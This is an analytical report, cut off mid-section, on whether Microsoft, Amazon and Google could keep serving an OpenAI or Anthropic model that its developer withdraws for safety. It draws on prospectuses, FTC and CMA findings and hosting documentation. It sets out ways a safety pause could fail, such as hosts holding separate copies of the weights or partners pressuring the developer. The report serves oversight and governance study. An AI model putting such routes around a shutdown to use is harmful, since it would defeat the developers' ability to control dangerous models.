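OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and for a few days the company seemed as if it might collapse. Nadella said then that Microsoft had what it needed to continue if OpenAI disappeared. He was reassuring customers in a crisis, and the companies have since rewritten their agreement. He was also presumably thinking of technology Microsoft already had, so his remark is better evidence about a model OpenAI withdraws than about one it never handed over.

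In April 2026, Nadella spoke to investors who wanted to know what Microsoft had lost when its exclusivity ended. Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* quotes him as saying that Microsoft had "a frontier model, royalty-free", with IP rights to 2032, and "we fully plan to exploit it". eWeek found the word "exploit" "unusually blunt", though in licensing it ordinarily means making commercial use of something. Nadella had good reason to make the licence sound strong to investors. He did not address what Microsoft would do if OpenAI asked it to stop using a model.

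Microsoft is more cautious in its *Form 10-K*, where it warns that changes in "our access to third-party technologies" could make its AI products less competitive. In a paragraph that names OpenAI as a partner, it adds that it has "limited ability to control or influence" the companies it works with. Such warnings are routine, and neither mentions safety, but they show that Microsoft doesn't present its access to other companies' models as guaranteed.

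A dispute with OpenAI would put at risk Microsoft's revenue from the company and the value of its stake. According to the same report, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 7 percent of its total, and owned roughly 25 percent of OpenAI.

The 17 agreements that Microsoft lists as exhibits to its report concern shares, pay and indemnities for its staff and directors, and do not include the OpenAI contract. American securities rules require companies to file contracts on which their business substantially depends, along with some other kinds. Microsoft states that its research and product development don't depend materially on any single licence, which may partly explain the omission. A prospectus from OpenAI would probably have to describe the licence in more detail, as Anthropic's did for its cloud partners. Microsoft signed its report on July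 29, 2026, so it cannot reflect any changes the companies made later.

By then Microsoft had also begun to rely on OpenAI to run some of the models in Copilot. When GPT-5.6 launched that month, the companies announced that Microsoft would serve the models itself and would "also access OpenAI models directly through the API", according to the trade publication IDM (2026). Microsoft (2026) told customers that OpenAI was a subprocessor for "OpenAI-operated models", which means that OpenAI handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf.

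A company with its own copy of a model, and the right to run it, would not ordinarily send its customers' requests to the developer. In its notice, Microsoft gives "quicker access" to new models as one reason for doing so. Preparing a large model to run in another company's data centres takes time, and the API could let Microsoft offer a model on the day of release instead of within 30 days. Cost or a shortage of chips might also have been a reason.

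Microsoft has been making itself less dependent on any one model in other ways. IDM reports that GPT-5.6 became the preferred model across several Copilot applications only two months after Microsoft made Anthropic's Claude the default in some of them. In July, Nadella told analysts, "You can't be subject to the refusals of one model", according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. He probably meant models that decline to answer, but he also mentioned business continuity. A Copilot that can switch models within weeks could cope if OpenAI withdrew one, which would give Microsoft less reason to insist on its rights.

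If Copilot uses a new model through the API on OpenAI's servers before Microsoft has a working copy, OpenAI can in practice withdraw the model by refusing Copilot's requests.

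## What Anthropic's contracts give Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Amazon, Google and Microsoft appear to have a right to sell access to Claude but no right to use the technology behind it. If so, none of them could lawfully start selling a Claude model that Anthropic had withheld, or keep selling one for long after Anthropic had withdrawn it. The resale contracts are unpublished, so this reading is based on Anthropic's prospectus, its accounting and the companies' announcements.

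### The prospectus and its exhibits

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, with 33 exhibits, many of them contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) identifies five as financing agreements with Google, the chip designer Broadcom and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Fourteen others cover matters such as office leases, a bank credit agreement, a chip lease and directors' pay. Rijo lists no agreement to resell Claude and no licence to its weights.

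Anthropic was able to leave its contracts with the three clouds out of its filing as ordinary commercial contracts, even though nearly half its revenue comes through those clouds. American rules require a company to file any contract on which its business substantially depends, and they give as an example a contract to sell the major part of a company's products. The three clouds together sell slightly less than half of Anthropic's, so no single resale agreement reaches that level. A contract that gave a competitor Claude's weights would have been harder to leave out, so the omission is mild evidence that no such contract exists.

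Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the agreements it did file, including chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the amounts of computing capacity tied to Amazon's. A company may black out only information that it treats as confidential and that is not material (important to investors). A clause letting Amazon run a model Anthropic had withheld would surely be material, so the blacked-out passages probably don't contain one.

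Press coverage of the prospectus explains how the cloud companies sell Claude but gives little detail on the legal terms. Hindustan Times quotes Anthropic's description of the companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Reuters, which saw a confidential draft, quotes a warning that conflicts of interest could affect Anthropic's access to computing power. Neither mentions a licence to Claude's weights, an exclusive right to sell Claude, or a rule about who may withdraw a model. This is only weak evidence that the contracts lack such terms, because reporters covering a share sale had little reason to look for them.

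Anthropic's accounting is more informative. When a cloud company sells $100 of Claude, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's fee as a sales and marketing cost. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic treats itself as the primary provider and the cloud companies as distribution channels. Under American accounting rules, a company may record the full price only if it controls the product or service until the customer receives it. If a cloud company bought the service from Anthropic and resold it as its own, Anthropic would normally record only what the cloud company paid.

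Anthropic and its auditors therefore seem to have concluded that Anthropic controls the Claude service even when Amazon or Google bills the customer. That conclusion fits a right to resell much better than a licence to the technology. But the accounting test depends on who is responsible for the service and who sets the price, so a cloud provider could count as a reseller under that test and still hold some other right under a separate contract.

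### What Amazon has announced

In its first announcement of the partnership, in 2023, Amazon said the deal would make Anthropic's "future foundation models accessible to millions of developers" through Bedrock. This probably means that Anthropic will put models on Bedrock when it releases them. The wording could also cover every model Anthropic trains, but a promise to release every model would have prevented Anthropic from ever holding one back for safety. The announcement gives no delivery dates and does not mention withheld models.

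In November 2024, Amazon said its cloud customers would be able to fine-tune new Claude models on their own data for a period before anyone else could. This is early access to a feature of models already on sale. The announcement does not offer Amazon or its customers a model before its release.

Fine-tuning could still complicate a withdrawal. Suppose Anthropic releases M, the imaginary model from earlier sections, and an insurance company fine-tunes it on Bedrock to read claims. If M turns out to be dangerous, the insurer's version probably is too, and Anthropic would want to withdraw both. Amazon would then have to switch off a model its customer had paid to adapt, and the announcements don't specify whether Anthropic can require this.

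Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude, so none of them can have a general exclusive right to sell it. Microsoft had to give up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, but none of the three had such a right over Claude to bargain over.

Press accounts of the prospectus describe only one termination clause, which covers Anthropic's purchases from Amazon. According to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, Anthropic cannot cancel its ten-year commitment to buy computing power unless Amazon commits a material breach (a serious violation of the contract). If selling a model that Anthropic had withdrawn counted as a material breach, Amazon would risk losing a commitment worth at least $110 billion. But the terms for reselling Claude may be in a different contract, and Anthropic might then have to keep buying computing power from Amazon while suing it for selling Claude.

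### Shares without votes

Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, but their shares are non-voting. Mint reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12 percent and that Amazon has neither a seat on Anthropic's board nor an observer, who would attend meetings without voting. Google's stake is capped at 14.99 percent. Press coverage of the prospectus doesn't mention whether Google has a board seat or observer.

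Each company can waive its own cap, according to Hindustan Times, so Anthropic can't rely on the caps to keep the stakes small. Much of Amazon's investment is in convertible notes, which are loans that it can exchange for shares. An amended filing in November showed that Amazon would own 14.7 percent of Anthropic after the IPO, and Google 13.7 percent. Converting all of Amazon's notes would have raised its stake to 23.8 percent, but Amazon "has elected not to waive" its cap, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The article does not explain how a 14.7 percent stake fits under a 12 percent cap. The cap may be a percentage of a larger total that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

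For a pause, Amazon and Google's lack of votes matters more than the size of their stakes. Both hold Class N shares, which become ordinary voting shares only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, as Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) explains. Even if Amazon waived its cap and converted every note, it would still have no vote on ordinary matters.

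Anthropic gives a company owned by its seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects a majority of the board, and its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to thezvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Amazon and Google therefore can't vote to replace the directors who decide on a pause.

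These limits determine whether a shareholder could make Anthropic reverse a pause. A partner might still be able to ignore the pause, because its contractual rights to a model don't depend on its shareholder votes. Microsoft could sell all its shares in OpenAI and, as far as the published terms show, keep its licence. Similarly, a clause in a resale contract could let Google keep running M even though Google has no say in who runs Anthropic.

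Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic do affect what the two companies would want. The stakes were worth more than $300 billion together at the $83 a share Anthropic charged on November 19, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each dollar on Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon, so a fall of $8, or roughly 10 percent, would cost it about $15 billion on paper. That is more than five times the increase in fees that Anthropic paid to all its resellers in the first half of 2026. If investors feared a long pause, Amazon would have a strong reason to argue against it. But it would have just as strong a reason to stop selling a dangerous model if a disaster involving Claude would hurt the share price more than the pause would.

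### How much the clouds sell

Cloud providers accounted for 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters. Most of that rise had happened by 2025, when Amazon and Google alone accounted for 47 percent, Reuters reported. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, so cloud providers accounted for about $7.8 billion of it.

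The cloud providers also seem to be keeping more of each sale than they did in 2025, when Reuters put their fee at about 16 cents per dollar. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic paid resellers $2.7 billion more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. If nearly all of that went to the three cloud providers, they kept about a third of each dollar of sales. Anthropic has other resellers, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower, but the cloud providers have more to lose from a withdrawal than they did a year earlier.

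Because of these sales, the cloud companies can make a withdrawal expensive for Anthropic even if they have no right to refuse it. Anthropic says more than 100,000 customers run Claude on Bedrock. If it withdrew M, many of them would ask their cloud company what to use instead, and the company could recommend another Claude model, a rival's model or one of its own. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies could favour their own models. Anthropic's customers can also leave at any time, while its computing bills stay fixed (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

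Withdrawing a model might also affect Anthropic's funding. According to Rijo, Google can make up to $30 billion of its investment depend on revenue targets, and Infobae reports that Google supplied $10 billion of that by buying shares alongside the public sale. Anthropic might miss a target if it withdrew its best-selling model, but the targets are redacted, so outsiders can't tell how likely that is. Missing one would do limited harm, since thezvi calculates that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. Amazon's remaining funding depends on Anthropic reaching certain levels of computing capacity, so withdrawing one model would probably not affect it.

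This influence would matter most before Anthropic decided what to do. If M turned out to be good at helping people make weapons, Anthropic could withdraw it at once, withdraw it after a month's notice, or add filters and keep selling it. Managers who knew that Amazon and Google would be furious about an immediate withdrawal might choose the filters, even if they would have withdrawn M if Anthropic sold it only directly to customers. Amazon and Google could therefore affect the decision without any legal right to M.

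Once Anthropic had decided, the cloud providers could complain, ask for more time or promote other models, but they could keep selling M only if a contract gave them the right to. Selling a large share of Anthropic's products can give them bargaining power, but it doesn't create that right.

The cloud providers also have reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Amazon, for example, describes Claude as one of the most popular model families on Bedrock. Withdrawing M would leave the other Claude models on sale, and many customers would presumably switch to one of those. Anthropic would then lose much less than the 48 percent of its revenue that comes through the cloud providers.

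### Notice to customers

Cloud companies promise customers notice before a service ends, because customers need time to rebuild whatever depends on it. In its 2025 Bedrock documentation, Amazon promised to keep a model available for at least 12 months after launch and to give customers at least six months' notice before its end-of-life date, when requests to the model start to fail. Google published shutdown dates for the Claude models on Vertex AI, typically about six months ahead. Microsoft marked ageing models on Foundry as legacy, then closed them to new deployments, then retired them. Anthropic promised customers of its own API at least 60 days' notice.

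Such schedules are meant for replacing an old model with a better one. If they also applied to safety withdrawals, a dangerous model could stay on sale for half a year after its developer decided to withdraw it.

In their general customer contracts, as they stood in 2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft promised about 12 months' notice before ending a service or an important feature, with some exceptions. Amazon could give less notice in an emergency, to comply with the law, or if it lost its licence to another company's technology. Google could give less to comply with the law, deal with a serious security risk or avoid a heavy technical or financial burden. Microsoft's exceptions covered security, legal reasons and the performance of its systems. The companies revise these contracts often. Removing one of many models might not count as ending an important feature, so it might not require this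 notice at all.

Amazon's exception for a lost licence fits a developer's pause best. If Anthropic ended Amazon's right to sell M, Amazon could use it to remove M quickly without judging how dangerous M was. An exception for security is less certain to apply. A model that helps people break into computers is plainly a security risk, but one that gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus may pose no risk to the cloud provider's own systems. Google's or Microsoft's lawyers would probably still find a way to justify removing such a model, since few companies would want to argue in court that they had to keep selling it.

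A cloud company's promise to its customers doesn't bind Anthropic. If Amazon removed M without the promised notice, the insurer from the earlier example might have a claim against Amazon, but it could not force Anthropic to keep supplying M.

The notice a cloud provider promises its customers could delay a withdrawal if Anthropic had promised the provider matching notice. A company that guarantees its customers six months' notice has good reason to demand at least as much from its supplier, so Amazon probably did. If the resale agreement contains such a promise without a safety exception, Anthropic would have to breach it to withdraw M at once, and Amazon could argue that it had the right to sell M until the notice period ended. If the agreement has a safety exception, the notice periods would hardly matter in a pause.

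The government-ordered shutdown in the summer of 2026 is weak evidence on this point, because contracts nearly always let a supplier obey the law, and Anthropic would not have that excuse for a voluntary pause.

No customer is entitled to notice about models that Anthropic has never released, so those models don't pose this problem. Google's and Microsoft's promises also excluded preview versions, which they offer for testing before a full launch. Releasing M as a preview first could leave Anthropic freer to withdraw it during the weeks when new dangers are most likely to be discovered.

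### The right to sell and the right to use

Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's technology and also sells Claude through Foundry. The published evidence on these two arrangements differs a great deal.

| | Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | The clouds' arrangements for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| What the companies have described | A right to use models and products; the October 2025 terms mention weights and inference code | A service that sells customers access to Claude for a fee |
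| End date | 2032 | Not published |
| Use in developing other AI | Allowed, with limits on computing power before AGI | No published term allows it |
| Released model withdrawn | The right to use it probably continues | The right to sell it probably ends, either at once or after a notice period |
| Finished model withheld | Disputed | Probably no right to sell it |

If OpenAI withdrew a model, Microsoft could cite its licence, which runs through 2032. Microsoft has no published terms that would support a similar response if Anthropic withdrew one.

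This evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that the clouds have only the right to sell access to Claude. Anthropic's accounting and its use of three competing resellers are both consistent with a right to sell. The lack of a filed licence is also evidence, because Anthropic had to tell investors about important risks, and a competitor's right to use Claude's weights would be an obvious one. Amazon would also have had good reason to announce such a licence, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's, to reassure its own investors.

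However, a resale contract can contain rights that neither side makes public. Companies that depend on another firm's software sometimes insist on a continuity clause, which lets them keep using the software if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting it. A cloud company that sells billions of dollars of Claude might well have asked for one. Whether the clause applied during a pause would depend on whether it covered a supplier that chose to stop support or only one that went bankrupt.

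The cloud providers' filings are little help in checking this. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with everything its partners filed with the US securities regulator in 2026, and found 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts. The two sides named each other in only four. Amazon was the only one of the three cloud providers among those four, and its valuation of the same convertible notes differed from Anthropic's by $15.7 billion.

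## What regulators and courts found in the unpublished contracts

Competition authorities in the United States and Britain have read the unpublished contracts between the cloud companies and the AI developers, and a lawsuit has made one early contract public. The authorities confirm that Microsoft had a broad licence to OpenAI's technology and that OpenAI had to disclose certain things to Microsoft, but the published text leaves out what they were. The authorities also report that Amazon could resell Claude and use it in its own services. Neither authority appears to have published a contract term covering models that a developer has withheld.

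### What the FTC asked for

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition and consumer regulator, can order companies to answer questions about their business even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, using what the companies supplied up to September 2024.

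The FTC ordered the companies to hand over all their agreements, including side letters (short supplementary contracts), and documents showing how much influence each partner had over the other. It asked specifically about decisions on the launch and "discontinuation of products and services". FTC staff may therefore have learned whether a cloud company has any say when a developer withdraws a model, but their published findings don't cover this.

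The staff blacked out passages and left out names to protect trade secrets. Many findings refer to "at least one partnership" or "one CSP" (cloud service provider), so readers often can't tell whether a term comes from Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's contract.

### Partners' access to models and methods

FTC staff describe AI models, training methods and source code as valuable property of the developers. They found that "multiple partnerships" gave the cloud companies access to some of these technologies, sometimes with rights to test or commercialise them. Only one of the three partnerships was with OpenAI. The other two, Amazon's and Google's, were with Anthropic, so at least one of those companies must have had some such access to Anthropic's technology.

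This finding is a reason to doubt the suggestion in Anthropic's prospectus and accounting that the cloud providers have only a right to resell Claude. But the finding's scope is unclear, because access to a model could mean a copy of its weights or only use through an API. The staff explain weights in their background chapter but don't mention them in their published findings on partners' access.

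Partners could also learn how to build models. One cloud company's notes on potential collaborations included "pretraining algorithmic insights", meaning knowledge about the first and largest stage of training. At least one partnership let the companies place employees in each other's teams, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about IP and technology. A partner's engineers would keep what they had already learned even if the developer paused and refused to deliver files.

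At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them, which is distillation or something close to it. The company expected this to speed up its own development.

### Advance notice and equal treatment

At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions, according to the FTC staff. If withholding a model counts as an important decision, the partner would have time to object before the developer announced it. The staff also mention a right to give input on certain matters, but blacked out which ones. They describe these rights as a potential way to influence a developer, and say that partners had used them to varying degrees.

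The contracts also differed on exclusivity. Some gave the cloud company exclusive or preferential treatment, and others required parity, meaning the developer must treat the partner's cloud as well as it treats other clouds or its own service. In at least one case, the developer effectively could not release a new model on its own API before launching it on the partner's cloud. It also could not keep substantially better models for its own customers. One cloud company said its "core ask" was to get models and updates at the same time as the developer's other outlets.

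A parity clause wouldn't interfere with a complete pause, because if Anthropic offered the imaginary model M to nobody, or withdrew it everywhere on the same day, every cloud would be in the same position as Anthropic's own API. But suppose Anthropic offered M only to a few hospitals through its own API, where it could monitor every request. A cloud company with a parity right could then claim M for its own customers. A developer bound by a parity clause might have to choose between releasing a model to everyone and releasing it to no one, unless the clause makes an exception for limited releases.

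### The British test of influence

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships as possible mergers. It can require companies to hand over contracts and internal documents, and it publishes its decisions after removing passages the companies consider confidential.

British law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to significantly affect another company's policy. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy in practice. The highest is a controlling interest, which usually comes from owning most of the votes. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial aims. The CMA can review a deal that takes a partner from one level to a higher one if the target's British sales or the companies' combined share of a British market is large enough.

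### Microsoft and OpenAI

After a 15-month investigation, the CMA decided in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. It considered the level of influence high, but found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. One important reason was that OpenAI had begun to depend less on Microsoft for computing power. Because Microsoft's influence had not risen to control, there was no merger to review.

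The decision describes the 2023 version of the contract, which was due to run until 2030. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's IP, except for certain IP, including technology related to AGI, and OpenAI kept identical rights. OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. On this description, Microsoft had no right to make OpenAI finish training a model, which helps a developer that wants to stop.

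The CMA deleted part of the sentence most relevant to a withheld model. Microsoft benefited from "disclosure obligations" that required OpenAI to disclose, among other things, whatever the deleted words described. If those words refer to model weights, OpenAI had to hand over its models, perhaps including unreleased ones. If they refer to research results or plans for new products, Microsoft might have known that M existed without having a copy. "Disclose" fits information better than a working model, but contracts also use the word for code and technical data.

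The CMA also deleted text in two other important places. It wrote that neither company could make OpenAI's models something, but removed the word or phrase, which was perhaps "open source" or "publicly available", since a ban on both companies selling the models would make no sense. It also removed the rest of a sentence beginning "Any use of OpenAI's IP", which presumably set a condition on Microsoft's use as well as OpenAI's. If that condition concerned safety, it would have been much broader than the guardrail phrase in the October 2025 terms, which covers only post-AGI models, but it could just as easily have concerned confidentiality.

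The companies' own descriptions of the contract were not always reliable. Both made claims to the CMA about provisions that required one company's consent. The CMA reports that their internal documents then revealed "numerous instances" of something it redacted. It introduces this finding with "However", so the documents probably contradicted the companies' claims. OpenAI also first claimed that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but later gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft had used its power.

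In early 2023, OpenAI talked to Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a third company because that company's software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, but OpenAI did reach a deal with Apple, and Microsoft seems to have been content with it. The CMA also found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through its supply of computing power. Microsoft could presumably have used that pressure to oppose a pause, even where the contract left the decision to OpenAI.

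The events that prompted the investigation show how a partner could help reverse a developer's decision without using a licence. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Two days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired him, then offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back, which it did on November 21. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver", although Altman might not have returned without its support.

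OpenAI employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman. The board wasn't pausing a model then, but employees who opposed a pause could make the same threat, and an offer of jobs from a large partner would make it believable. The threat would be stronger if the partner had a licence, because the employees could keep working with much of the same technology.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

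The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes two separate rights to Claude. Anthropic made a long-term commitment to offer future generations of its models on Bedrock, and it licensed its models to Amazon for use in Amazon's own services. Neither right was exclusive. Because the commitment refers to generations of models, Anthropic could probably withhold one model from a generation without breaching it, but the CMA deleted the passage that follows.

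The licence lets Amazon distribute Claude and also use it to improve its own applications and create new ones. Amazon told the CMA that its engineers would use the models through Bedrock, so if M were no longer available on Bedrock, Amazon's own products would presumably lose it too. The CMA's decision doesn't mention a right to a separate copy of the weights or to Anthropic's training methods.

Amazon also had a right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and to raise concerns about them. The CMA deleted most of the details. Withdrawing a best-selling model would surely be a significant business issue, so Amazon could expect to be heard, but the published wording gives it no veto.

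The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because it had no power to review the partnership either way. Anthropic's British sales were no more than £70 million a year, and the two companies together did not supply 25 percent or more of any product or service in Britain.

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA's) *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) records that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for review. Anthropic told the East Anglian Daily Times that the CMA had found no material influence. In TechRepublic's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks*, a Google spokesperson says that Anthropic is free to use several cloud providers and that "we don't demand exclusive tech rights". This statement does not rule out Google having non-exclusive rights.

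### Why control is a separate question

A finding that Microsoft doesn't control OpenAI doesn't settle whether Microsoft may run a model OpenAI has withheld. Suppose OpenAI finishes a model and decides to offer it to nobody, but Microsoft runs a licensed copy anyway. OpenAI's policy would be unchanged, and Microsoft would not have determined anything OpenAI does. The CMA could therefore have reached the same conclusion about control even if the contract had entitled Microsoft to every model as soon as its training ended.

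The CMA treats IP rights as a possible source of control, but only because a partner might use them to steer the developer. It found that Microsoft had an exclusive licence but did not control OpenAI.

The CMA was also worried that Microsoft might restrict its rivals' access to OpenAI's models, which could harm competition. A pause raises nearly the opposite danger, that Microsoft would make a model available when OpenAI wanted nobody to have it. Competition authorities had little reason to ask what a partner could do with a model that was not on sale.

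### The contract in Musk's lawsuit

Outsiders can check the exact wording of the 2019 agreement, the exhibit from Musk's trial, but not that of a contract they know only from a regulator's summary. The agreement is the natural place to look for how the companies first handled the delivery of weights, the limits on Microsoft's use of them, and Microsoft's rights if the partnership ended. Because of its age, it is only limited evidence about a pause today.

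According to the CMA, Microsoft was at first solely responsible for selling the partnership's technology. A contract like that almost has to provide for OpenAI delivering its models to Microsoft, because otherwise nobody could sell them. In 2021 the companies replaced it with one that let OpenAI sell some technology itself, so delivery to Microsoft was no longer essential. They replaced the contract again in 2023.

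The 2021 and 2023 versions were "amended and restated", meaning lawyers wrote out the whole contract again with the changes included. They usually keep clauses that nobody objects to, so a delivery clause from 2019 would be reasonable evidence of what the 2023 contract said. It would be weak evidence of the current terms, which the companies negotiated after OpenAI had become a large business with its own customers.

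The FTC staff also quoted Nadella's claim in a November 2023 interview that Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI. This doesn't show that the contract supported his claim. The staff had demanded the contracts but may have quoted the interview because it was already public.

### Which findings still hold

The regulators finished their work before the October 2025 and April 2026 changes to Microsoft's contract, and before much of the growth in Anthropic's business.

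| What the regulators found | Whether it still holds |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence is exclusive and runs to 2030 | No. It is non-exclusive and runs through 2032 |
| The licence excludes AGI | No, for models and products. AGI may still affect research IP |
| OpenAI must host all its models on Azure | No. It may use any cloud, though its products ship first on Azure |
| OpenAI must disclose certain things to Microsoft | Unknown. The companies' announcements don't mention it |
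| OpenAI decides which models to develop | Probably. No published term changes this |
| Microsoft does not control OpenAI | Probably. OpenAI now depends even less on Microsoft's computing power |
| At least one developer must give its partner's cloud parity with its own API | Unknown, partly because FTC staff did not name the partnership |
| Amazon has a non-exclusive licence to use Claude in its services | Probably. Amazon has since invested much more in Anthropic |
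| Anthropic's British sales are too small for a merger review | Almost certainly not. Its worldwide revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 |

The disclosure duty matters most for a withheld model. Microsoft and OpenAI could have dropped the duty when they signed a new main agreement in October 2025. But Microsoft kept its rights to weights, so some version of the duty has probably survived, though it may apply only to models that OpenAI has released.

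## Who holds the weights and who can switch a hosted model off

A developer can switch off a hosted model without help only if the developer runs the servers. Anthropic runs them for Claude in Microsoft's Foundry, but Amazon runs them in Bedrock and Google runs them in one of its two Claude services. Microsoft runs most of the OpenAI models it offers on Azure. Anthropic has sworn that it cannot shut down Claude at all on the US military's systems.

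Most of the evidence is technical documentation, which shows what a host is able to do with a model but not what it is allowed to do. For example, if Amazon had promised to remove any Claude model within an hour of a request, its customer documentation probably wouldn't mention it. The companies also write this documentation for customers who worry about their data, so they explain who can read a customer's prompts in much more detail than who can copy the weights.

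### How a request reaches a model

On a cloud service, a customer's request first reaches a gateway, which checks who the customer is and records the charge. The gateway passes the request to a server that has the weights and computes the answer. One company can own the servers while another operates the model on them.

A company that controls either the gateway or the servers can refuse requests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each control the gateway their customers use, so each could cut off its own customers from M, the imaginary model from earlier sections. Whether the developer could also cut them off depends on who operates the servers.

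Access keys let a customer send requests, and the cloud company usually issues or checks them. Encryption keys unlock stored files, so whoever controls the keys for the weights could decide whether a new server can load the model. The companies publish a lot about access keys but very little about encryption keys for weights. Anthropic lets customers of one service supply their own encryption keys, but those protect the customers' files, not Claude's weights.

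### Amazon's deployment accounts

Amazon keeps a separate Model Deployment Account for each developer in every region where Bedrock operates, according to *Data protection* in AWS's Bedrock documentation. Each account is a closed-off part of Amazon's cloud with its own access rules. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the developers have no access to them.

After a developer delivers a model, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software in the account. A deep copy duplicates files instead of linking to the originals, so Anthropic could delete M from its own systems without affecting the copy in Bedrock. AWS mentions only software here, but the software can't produce answers without the weights, so the account almost certainly contains both.

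AWS says this separation protects customers by keeping developers from reading customers' prompts and the answers they receive. In a pause, it would also keep Anthropic from checking whether Amazon had shut M down. Anthropic could send a test request as an ordinary customer, but a refusal would show only that Amazon had closed that one route.

Amazon also does some of the monitoring for misuse. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon staff may review customers' prompts and answers for certain models without sharing them with the developer. Some developers make this review a condition of letting Amazon offer their models. Developers can therefore attach safety conditions to hosting, but under this one Amazon would see dangerous uses of M that Anthropic could not.

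AWS doesn't specify who controls the encryption keys for the weights. It also doesn't describe any step where the developer must approve a new server, so the Bedrock team can probably load a delivered model whenever it needs more capacity. If so, Amazon could physically keep running M after Anthropic told it to stop.

OpenAI has been free to sell its models through Bedrock since Microsoft's exclusivity ended in April 2026. AWS makes no exception for OpenAI in its description of the accounts that hold Bedrock's models, so Amazon presumably runs OpenAI's models from copies that OpenAI can't reach. Unless OpenAI and Amazon agreed on something different, a model sold through both Azure and Bedrock has two hosts with their own copies, and OpenAI would need both hosts to switch it off.

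Amazon's customers can also buy Claude through a service that Anthropic operates. AWS checks customers' identities and bills them, while Anthropic runs the models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* and AWS's own comparison with Bedrock. Anthropic could switch M off on this service without asking Amazon, although the servers are mostly Amazon's. However, Anthropic directs customers to Bedrock if they need certain government security approvals or need Amazon to be the only company processing their data. Many hospitals and public agencies therefore probably use Bedrock, where Anthropic can't switch M off.

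### Google's two Claude services

Google Cloud labels its two Claude services "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed". The Google-managed one is part of Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Google operates it and controls how much each customer may use and how it handles their data.

According to *Claude at scale on Google Cloud* (Larbi and Nardini, 2026), Google's platform supplies the computing power, adds servers as demand grows and moves requests when a region is short of capacity. A request that would normally go to Iowa might go to Belgium instead. Google must therefore keep copies of a model in several regions, and would have to withdraw M from all of them to switch it off. If Google shut down only the servers in Iowa, the platform would presumably send their requests elsewhere.

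Google also sets its own retirement dates for Claude models, which can differ from Anthropic's, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. In November 2026 Google still offered Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, none of which Anthropic listed for Foundry or for the service it runs on AWS. These were old models due for ordinary retirement, and Anthropic presumably had no objection, but they show that a host can keep a model running on its own timetable.

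The Google-managed service also includes the Mythos models, which Anthropic offers only to a limited group of customers. They count as withheld models in the sense used here, so Google already runs such models with Anthropic's agreement. If Anthropic decided to cut off those customers too, it would need Google's help to shut down the Google-managed copies.

Google doesn't appear to have published anything like Amazon's statement that developers can't enter the deployment accounts. It must have the weights on its servers to run the service, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic can access those copies or who controls their encryption keys.

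Anthropic operates the other service, also on Google's hardware, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*. There it could stop M itself.

### Claude in Foundry

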